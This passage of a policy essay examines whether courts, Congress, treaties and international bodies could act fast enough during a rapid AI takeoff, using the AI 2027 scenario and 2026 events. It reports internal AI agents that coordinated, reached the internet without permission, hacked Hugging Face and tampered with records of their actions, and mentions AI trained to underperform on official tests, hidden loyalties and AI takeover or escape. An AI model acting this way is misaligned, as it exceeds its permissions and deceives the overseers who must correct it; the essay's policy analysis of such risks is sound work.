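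The Pentagon Papers case moved even faster. The *New York Times* began printing the documents on 13 June 1971, and two days later the government asked a court to stop it. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, again by six to three. The Court could decide quickly because earlier cases had set a strong presumption against censorship before publication, and the government had not overcome it. All nine justices wrote separate opinions. In dissent, Justice Harlan complained that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish".

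In both cases, everyone involved knew what the dispute was about. Truman had announced the seizure of the steel mills on national radio and television, and newspapers had already printed some of the Pentagon Papers. The Court also only had to approve or reject something the government wanted to do, without designing a system for running steel mills or handling secrets.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

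Anthropic's case is the best recent test of how courts handle disputes over advanced AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a business out of defence work. Because the Pentagon relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, both on 9 March 2026.

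The first rulings came within a month. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while it considered the case.

The final rulings took much longer and were split the same way. In August the California court held that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*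 (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, more than eight months after the company sued.

This was an easier case to bring than most disputes about a takeoff would be. The government had named Anthropic publicly, the harm was plain, and the company could afford good lawyers. Yet a takeoff at the pace of AI 2027's race ending would have been nearly over before the courts finished. At that speed, the temporary orders matter most because they determine what happens while the outcome is still open. Anthropic also warned investors in October that the case could damage its reputation whatever the result.

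### After a leak like the one in October 2027

If a newspaper revealed Agent-4, Congress could hold hearings within days and pass a short law within two weeks, such as a 60-day ban on OpenBrain using the model for research. Such a law would need little technical detail, but it would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress can override a veto quickly once it has a bill. In 1973 it overrode President Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution in two weeks, though members had been working on versions of that law for about three years. In the race ending, the President sides with the company and Congress has no such bill ready.

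A temporary halt would also leave the harder work undone. Someone would have to define which uses of a model count as research, decide what evidence would show it was safe, and find inspectors able to check. Congress usually leaves such details to an agency, which often needs a year or more to write binding rules. Even Trump's task force, which doesn't have to write rules, has 120 days to produce its first assessment of AI's risks and opportunities, twice as long as the public window in the race ending.

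Congress and the courts can thus settle a clear question in weeks if someone puts it to them, but they have seldom written new rules for an unfamiliar technology that quickly. A law passed beforehand could turn the problem of Agent-4 into a question a judge could answer. One example is the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026, which Lau and colleagues summarise in their October roundup. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if a disaster from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control was both foreseeable and close. The disaster would have to threaten to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or to do $1 billion in damage. After safety advocates called the bill too weak, Anthropic said it would reconsider those thresholds. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 was inconclusive and might not have met them. The Commerce Department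 would also have had to make the request, and the President can fire its head.

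## How fast can other governments and international bodies act?

An American law could stop OpenBrain but not DeepCent, and fear that China would pull ahead is one of the main arguments in *AI 2027* against stopping. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree to halt both companies. Governments have sometimes reached agreements within weeks of a crisis, but those that depend on inspecting a rival have usually taken years. By December 2026, nobody had a working system for checking what an AI company does inside its data centres.

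### Treaties and their timelines

Before an agreement can bind anyone, governments have to recognize the same problem, settle the terms, find a way to verify compliance, and ratify the result under their own laws.

| Agreement | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons | Sarin attack near Damascus, 21 August 2013 | First inspectors arrive, 1 October 2013 | 41 days |
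| Convention on warning of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Adopted, 26 September 1986 | 5 months |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | Signed, 20 June 1963 | 8 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (limits the spread of nuclear weapons) | Signed, 1 July 1968 | In force, 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposed, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
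| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Proposed, 8 December 1953 | Statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Formal talks begin, 31 October 1958 | In force, 10 October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |

A crisis can greatly shorten the first step. The Soviet government said nothing in public about Chernobyl for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that obliges countries to warn one another of such accidents, and it took effect the next month. The hotline was also agreed soon after a crisis, the one over missiles in Cuba. Both agreements covered only communication, and neither required countries to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

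Negotiators can also save time by leaving out the hardest issue. American, British and Soviet diplomats finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in eleven days in July 1963, after nearly five years of argument about inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The diplomats avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal. Each side's own instruments could already detect explosions in the air, under water and in space, so the treaty needed no inspectors. A treaty that also bans underground tests was not adopted until 1996 and has still not come into force.

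The time needed for ratification varies most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the approval of its three sponsors and 40 other countries, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the US Senate's approval. An American president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Kennedy did with the hotline to Moscow, but a later president can abandon it, as Trump did with Obama's Iran nuclear deal in 2018. UN Security Council orders don't need ratification. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. The United States and China could use the Council to impose an AI agreement on everyone else, but each has a veto and could block any order aimed at itself.

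Inspectors reached Syria within six weeks because an international chemical weapons inspectorate, with trained staff and tested methods, had existed since 1997. But Syria did not declare everything, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. The IAEA had to start from nothing, and it approved its first inspection system in 1961, more than three years after it opened. It did not begin to cover all the nuclear material in a country until the 1970s.

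### The EU AI Act and models kept in America

The European Union's AI Act is the most important foreign law on advanced AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act's bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. But the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

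Wherever they are based, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the largest risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

But these duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. It could therefore require almost nothing of a model that an American company uses only for its own research in the United States, which is how OpenBrain uses Agent-4. If OpenBrain sold Agent-3-mini in Europe, officials could ask how the company had trained it, and the answers might reveal that a stronger model existed, but officials would still have no authority over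 that model. Europe could apply political pressure by threatening OpenBrain's other business there, but the company could decide that its lead was worth more.

Some foreign governments can influence the supply of chips. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, considers control of the supply chain essential to enforcing a pause and notes how much of the world's chipmaking depends on Taiwan's TSMC. But cutting off new chips would take effect slowly, because a company could keep using the ones it had, and the supplement's one-year takeoff does not depend on adding more.

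### What inspectors would have to check

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a pause would have to cover several leading developers in several countries, and that each would need proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but added that such verification systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Negotiating that treaty took about six years and drew on two decades of earlier arms control.

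Inspectors would first need to locate the advanced chips. This is the easiest part, since few companies make them and a large data centre is visible from space, but secret sites and smuggled chips would still be a problem.

They would then have to find out what the chips are doing, which nobody can see from outside. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI researchers. Researchers have proposed that chips save regular snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could rerun a sample and compare it with the company's account. Inspectors would also have to know that no other chips are in use, and they would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. A country would hesitate to give that access if a rival had already stolen one of its models, as China steals Agent-2 in AI 2027.

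In a software-driven takeoff, researchers can look for better algorithms in many small experiments, which a limit on the size of training runs would not cover. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. It would introduce the controls in stages and could delay superintelligence for decades. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify than a count of chips, because ideas leave little physical trace. Underground nuclear tests posed a similar problem, and negotiators left them out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

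Anthropic points out that an agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Governments could write those rules, train inspectors and fit chips with monitoring equipment before a takeoff. If they waited until a superhuman coder existed, they would have to do all of it during the takeoff.

By late 2026, there were few international tools for inspecting AI developers or controlling the pace of their work. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but cannot inspect anyone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement which says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub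 Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Why a fast takeoff makes a deal harder

At Agent-4's fiftyfold pace of research, OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent equals more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The leader therefore has much more to lose by stopping, because a two-month pause that the follower ignored would wipe out the whole lead. The scenario's President faces this situation when turning down China's offer of a pause.

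A country that is behind in AI and expects to be helpless within months may prefer a dangerous move now, such as sabotage or an attack on the leader's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of situation in 1995 as a commitment problem. A country about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger.

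To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the follower values an attack today at 25 points, net of the damage it would suffer, and expects only 5 points once the leader has superintelligence. A deal worth 30 points to the follower could leave both sides better off than an attack, but the follower won't accept it if it thinks the leader will cut its value to 5 next year. In a ten-year takeoff, the balance would shift gradually, and the two sides could keep adjusting their agreement. Each would also have longer to find out whether the other was cheating.

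Companies face a milder version of the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since each would rather everyone slowed down but none will do it alone. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is ahead.

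This argument assumes that whoever gets superintelligence first will control it. If both governments think the first superintelligence might act against its makers, being first is worth much less. Each would then want to stop as long as the other did, and the problem would be verifying that the other had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that people must coordinate to slow.

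A fast takeoff might create that shared fear sooner than a slow one, because the warning signs would be more dramatic. Shared fear helped restart diplomacy in 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, although his administration had earlier shown little interest. The two countries did not need to trust each other before talking. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that they should cooperate on practical matters while competing. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue similarly attributes its progress to mutual interest.

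Fear has often led governments to set up hotlines and promise to talk. It has not yet led either country to give up any of its position in AI, which a pause would require. Fear could even make them less willing to do so if each government were more afraid of the other than of the technology.

### The companies' calls for an international body

Four days after Anthropic's June essay, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when safety or society needed time to catch up. The same essay lists an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that would make such a slowdown necessary, among OpenAI's three main goals. It suggests that AI systems could be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

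In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he cited the IAEA and the rules for aviation and international finance as models. It also identifies enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. Access to American models might persuade smaller countries to join. The offer is weaker for China, which has its own leading developers and would have to accept rules set by a US-led forum.

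OpenAI became more specific on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would press for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. Two weeks later, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

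These are serious requests from the companies that such a body would regulate, so governments have less reason to fear that the industry would fight it. But companies cannot create an inspection agency with authority in other countries. Goldstein also points out that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, whose refusal might be the greatest obstacle.

### Talks between the United States and China

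The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration.

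Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, but expectations were low. In July, consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the first meeting would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Washington Examiner). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in New York talks that covered both trade and AI.

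Later that week, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue.

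The agreement on the channel came more than five months after Mythos's debut in April. That is about as long as the nuclear accident convention took after Chernobyl, and more than twice as long as the public's warning about Agent-4 in the race ending. The channel was still unfinished in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

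Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The report does not describe the guardrails. Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises the disagreement. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

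According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither that exchange nor the incident channel would require a country to reveal a model it didn't plan to release. If Agent-4 existed under these arrangements, China might get an alert after a serious incident, but only if American officials knew about it and chose to report it.

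## Is speed the real reason, and what would bring in other deciders?

Speed is only part of the reason so few people make the decisions in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain also keeps its best models secret, and nobody has passed rules for them in advance. Secrecy can keep the number of deciders small even when development is much slower. The Manhattan Project took about three years and employed more than 100,000 people, yet Harry Truman learned the details only when he became President in April 1945.

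The argument that a short takeoff narrows control runs like this:

1. To change what a company does with an AI model, outsiders need knowledge, legal authority and a means of enforcement.
2. When takeoff starts, the company and the President have most of this, and everyone else has little.
3. Outsiders need many months, or years, to get the rest.
4. The most important choices come before superintelligence, and outsiders can't easily undo them later.
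5. Takeoff lasts about a year.
6. The company and the President therefore make most of the important choices.

Only one step in the argument, the year-long takeoff, concerns speed. Creating regulators and negotiating inspection treaties takes many months, but Congress and the Supreme Court have settled clear questions within weeks. Outsiders start with little authority because of current law, which Congress could change before takeoff begins. The least certain step is the claim that outsiders can't undo the choices later. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Oversight Committee would eventually give up its power.

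### Changing one factor at a time

Outsiders' warning time is the length of the takeoff multiplied by the share that remains when they find out. In the race ending, the Agent-4 leak comes seven months into a nine-month takeoff, so two-ninths remain. The table, which comes from a separate calculation, applies that share to every secret takeoff. It allows 13 months to make new rules, with one month for an emergency law and a year for an agency to work out the details. It allows two months for a court to enforce existing rules, about as long as the steel mills case took in 1952. All these times are rough estimates.

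| Takeoff | Warning | Time outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| One year, secret, no rules | 2.7 months | 13 months |
| Five years, secret, no rules | 13 months | 13 months |
| One year, public, no rules | 12 months | 13 months |
| One year, secret, rules passed beforehand | 2.7 months | 2 months |
| One year, public, rules passed beforehand | 12 months | 2 months |

Making a secret takeoff five times as long helps about as much as making a one-year takeoff public. Either change would give outsiders roughly the time they need to make new rules, with none to spare.

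If the company kept a five-year takeoff secret to the end, outsiders would get no warning, but keeping it secret that long would be hard. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 250 Americans who know everything about Agent-2 has a 0.1% chance of going public in any year. The chance that at least one does is 22% over one year and 71% over five. A short takeoff is therefore easier to keep secret. Long secrets are still possible, though. The Bush administration kept its warrantless monitoring secret for four years.

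The nearest real test of how a public takeoff would go is 2026, when news came out about Mythos, the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's faster progress, but Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by December. The test is imperfect because no company had announced a superhuman coder, which might have frightened more legislators into acting. Publicity can also matter before anyone has new legal powers, as it does in the slowdown ending.

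Passing rules beforehand does the most to cut the time outsiders need, but a court can't enforce a limit if nobody knows a company has crossed it. In the table, a secret takeoff leaves outsiders less than a month to spare even with rules in place. If those rules also required OpenBrain to report its first superhuman coder, they would have nearly the whole year.

So narrow control neither requires a fast takeoff nor always follows from one. Speed mainly makes secrecy and lack of preparation more harmful. It matters most for bodies that need years to act, such as a new regulator or a foreign government that wants inspections. It matters less for Congress, which can act within weeks if enough members and the President agree.

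### Do companies and governments simply choose narrow control?

Some of the secrecy in AI 2027 comes too early for the takeoff to have caused it. OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, two months before the first superhuman coder. Real companies were also secretive well before AI did much of their research. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The Trump administration also had time to publish its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but chose not to.

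People's choices therefore explain much of who gets to decide, but speed affects those choices. The more a model speeds up research, the more a company gains from each month of exclusive use, and the more reason it has to keep the model to itself.

A slower takeoff would also let voters replace the people making the choices. The scenario's takeoff begins in March 2027 and ends by April 2028, with no federal general election during that time. A five-year takeoff starting in the same month would include one presidential election and two congressional elections. A President who preferred to keep decisions within a small group might lose to a candidate who didn't.

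### Would several leading companies spread power?

OpenBrain's large lead is another possible reason so few people get to decide. AI Futures Project tested this in a story about three American companies whose AI progress is a month apart. In the story, Congress passes a security-testing bill after a model released early kills four patients. Legislators have already debated the bill for a long time, so preparation as well as competition helps it pass.

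When OpenBrain's safety memo leaks in that story, the government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI test each other. Selected congressional committees get the full report, and the public gets a redacted one. But the President alone decides to shut down Agent-4. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to the rival, and sets up an Oversight Committee. Because of the competition, Congress gets much more information and one new law, but the executive still makes the largest decisions.

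Companies only a month apart may also have AIs of very different ability, because at Agent-4's pace even a one-month lead equals years of ordinary progress. Several companies would have to stay within days of each other for their AIs to remain roughly equal, unless they shared their work or a rule slowed the leader.

### AI as normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to shape the results. They reject the idea that whoever has the best model will control events. After a company builds a more capable model, someone must turn it into useful products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. This can be slow, as in American air traffic control, which still relies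 on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

On this view, society could take longer than a year to transform even if the takeoff inside OpenBrain took only one, because hospitals, armies and courts would adopt the AI at their own speed. The people who run them would also have a say in how it was adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to change this, because an AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design.

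In 2025 they also thought AI was nowhere near improving itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, makes that harder to believe. But they do not base their argument on that claim, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

A better test is whether AI can do serious harm before a company releases it, and the Hugging Face hack is evidence that it can. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents, which no customer had deployed, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The hack was far less serious than a takeover, but it shows that rules which apply only at release can come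 too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the wider economy, where slow adoption gives ordinary institutions time. It is weaker for hacking, which needs no cooperation from the target, and for a government that orders its own agencies to adopt AI quickly.

### AI-enabled coups and the case for a small circle

Research on coups helps explain why government adoption of AI matters so much. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identified three main dangers behind power grabs like those in AI 2027: the replacement of officials with AIs loyal only to a leader, hidden loyalties in widely used AIs, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful abilities.

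A fast takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous because it turns a small lead in time into a large gap in ability. But replacing officials with obedient AIs would be dangerous even if it took twenty years, and an AI's hidden loyalty could also survive a slow takeoff. Slowing AI down would therefore not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to check their AIs for hidden loyalties.

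Chan and colleagues similarly argue that constitutional checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that could help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. That would distribute some of the AI capability as well as the authority to decide.

The argument against adding deciders is that each one increases the risk of leaks and delay. At the invented leak rate used above, going from 250 insiders to 2,500 would raise the chance of at least one leak in a year from 22% to 92%. A leak might inform Congress if it went to the *New York Times*, but it might end America's lead if it went to a foreign government. A larger group might also take longer to decide in an emergency, such as an AI breaking out of a company's computers.

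These drawbacks depend on what outsiders get to see. A congressional committee could read test results without holding a copy of the model, and an ally could vote on a decision without learning the algorithms. The scenario's small circle also fails to keep Agent-4 secret from China, whose leaders learn about it before Congress does. There is therefore a good case for restricting model weights and algorithms to a small circle, but a much weaker one for restricting evidence that a model is unsafe.

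### Reporting on internal models

The most direct way to reduce secrecy is to make companies tell outsiders about models they use internally. California already requires some of this. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes two federal bills that would do more.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to explain publicly how it weighs risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. It would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research, a requirement that should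 cover a superhuman coder.

Both measures would mainly inform the executive branch, which in AI 2027 already knows about Agent-4. The company would still make the decisions, so reporting would widen control only if Congress also received the warnings or the company published them.

Companies may object that disclosure helps competitors and China. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading companies in the US and China probably already know the general trends, though they would keep some recent breakthroughs secret. They want the law to require public disclosure about risk management but let companies decide what to publish about the underlying science.

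Self-reporting also depends on the company's honesty and judgement. Chan and colleagues suggest having independent evaluators test models before internal use, or placing inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. An inspector could follow the argument over Agent-4 without waiting for the company to classify it as an incident.

### Protecting whistleblowers

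In AI 2027, Congress learns about Agent-4 only through a whistleblower, and OpenBrain has already pushed out others who seem likely to speak up. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report lawbreaking, security weaknesses or dangers to public safety at AI companies.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes building such protection into any government-led AI project. Staff would have formal ways to dissent and protected channels for emergencies. The project would have to report upwards at regular intervals, when it reached set amounts of computing power, and when it detected worrying abilities. Regular reports would matter because a whistleblower might not come forward in time.

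The employee would decide when to raise the alarm, and whoever received the warning would decide what to do. The main objection is that the employee could be wrong or reveal secrets that help a hostile government. A confidential channel to Congress would reduce the security risk, but members would need technical staff to judge evidence as ambiguous as the evidence against Agent-4.

### Laws that take effect at a threshold

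A threshold law would apply only once AI reached a level of ability that Congress had named in advance. Suppose Congress chose the superhuman coder. When an independent evaluator confirmed that a company had one, the company would have to notify Congress, admit inspectors and stop expanding its use of AI in research until it passed certain tests. Congress would have set the trigger and the duties, the evaluator would decide whether the company had met the trigger, and a court could review the result.

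Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare such measures early and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They want policymakers to consider rules such as limits on how much an AI's abilities may increase in a given period. Fist and colleagues favour a softer version, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write guidelines with "if-then" commitments. Crossing a risk threshold would prompt officials to consider moving people and chips from automated AI research into safety, defence and wider use of existing AI. They want Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

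The choice of trigger determines how much time is left before superintelligence. On the takeoff supplement's median dates, a trigger at the superhuman coder leaves thirteen months, one at the superhuman AI researcher leaves nine, and one at the superintelligent AI researcher leaves five.

But an early trigger is more likely to restrict AI that turns out to be safe, and legislators may pick the wrong measure. A company could also train its AI to do badly on the official test. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could usually catch this by retraining the model on the tested tasks and searching the company's records. They would need deep access to the company and would have to work quickly. If an agency under the President ran the test, Congress would also have to rely on the executive for the facts.

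### Approval by Congress before government use

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposes a different role for Congress. A single obedient AI could do the work of a whole department, so O'Keefe compares choosing one to appointing a senior official, which requires the Senate's consent.

Congress would first list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the United States. It would then ban AI from those functions by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems that pose little danger.

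To use a more powerful AI, the President would send Congress a detailed plan covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, and who could use it and for what. Congress could demand changes and would then vote on an ordinary law approving that particular system. The law could expire after a set time and list which later updates were allowed. Officials and suppliers who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

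O'Keefe accepts the concern that Congress is too divided and knows too little about AI, and proposes a new office of AI experts under Congress's control. The office would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, as well as some neutral staff.

O'Keefe's plan also makes gridlock less dangerous to liberty, though more harmful to the government. If Congress did nothing, the ban would stay in place, whereas in AI 2027 doing nothing lets OpenBrain carry on. Requiring consent could therefore block a useful system for months. But the Justice Department would normally bring the criminal cases, so a President determined to ignore the law might face little immediate resistance.

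This proposal would make it harder for a President to replace prosecutors or domestic troops with loyal AIs, but it would not stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 for its own research. It therefore works best alongside a threshold law, which would cover the company.

### AI 2040

The *AI 2040* plan addresses speed directly by delaying superintelligence. In its scenario, AI Futures Project would expect superintelligence in 2030 without the delay. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the delay would work.

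The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that an AI project using the chips still hidden would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

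From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and spend several years using those AIs to work on safety. Around 2040, if people have become very confident that the AIs are safe, they give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and other governments keep running ordinary policy.

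The American and Chinese governments would make the main decisions. Other countries would get inspections, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI. Power would be spread much more widely than under OpenBrain's committee, though most governments would still have little of it.

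Much depends on politics that the plan takes for granted, since American leaders in the story make only good choices by design. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, because a presidential candidate could win votes by promising to nationalise the companies. The tools for checking data centres are also immature. Fist and colleagues report that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them, even on an optimistic count.

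*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers the criticism that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. It argues that ten years of openly published research would give companies and governments far more chances to learn than a secret race would. That is a good answer about AI research, but a treaty between two rivals would be much harder to adjust than a company's plans. If either side withdrew, as the United States did from the Iran nuclear deal, a fast takeoff could begin with many more chips than before.

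The Institute for Progress suggests starting smaller, with the United States using its AI talks with China to write joint risk guidelines and prepare for verification.

### Slowing American companies first

A company can slow down on its own. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face hack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reports. But the company alone decides when such a pause ends. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) instead proposes that the federal government set the pace for every leading American company.

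| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Fixed shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to openly published safety research | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
| Older models for research | Companies may do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
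| Limit on risk | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a set level | Everything depends on the assessors' judgement |

The nine-month rule would interfere most directly with the takeoff supplement's feedback loop. A superhuman coder that finished training in March 2027 could not work on AI research until December, the month superintelligence arrives in the race ending. The delay would also reduce secrecy, because companies would have a reason to sell a new model while they waited, and the public would probably see it before it changed the company's research.

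The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk in the long run because it would reward companies for using safer methods, even if they were slower. The example limit it suggests averages a 1% chance per company per month of AIs taking over irreversibly. With three companies, it estimates that this would lower the total chance from 75% at full speed to about 40%.

The government would set the rules, though some might need approval from Congress. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that companies followed them. The auditors could be private firms, a public agency or even representatives of rival companies.

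The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That is longer than America's lead, which the project puts at four to eight months, because China now learns so much from American companies' models and algorithms. Slowing down in America could therefore add about a year, even allowing for the usual objection that China would catch up. The extra year would roughly double the length of the supplement's takeoff, and outsiders could use it to make new rules if they knew what was happening.

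A government could also misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules might let officials slow every company except a favourite. Fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse than rules based on a company's estimated risk, because fixed shares apply equally to everyone, while a hostile official could pressure the people making the estimates. Partly because of the potential for misuse, Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They would prepare the tools without committing to use them.

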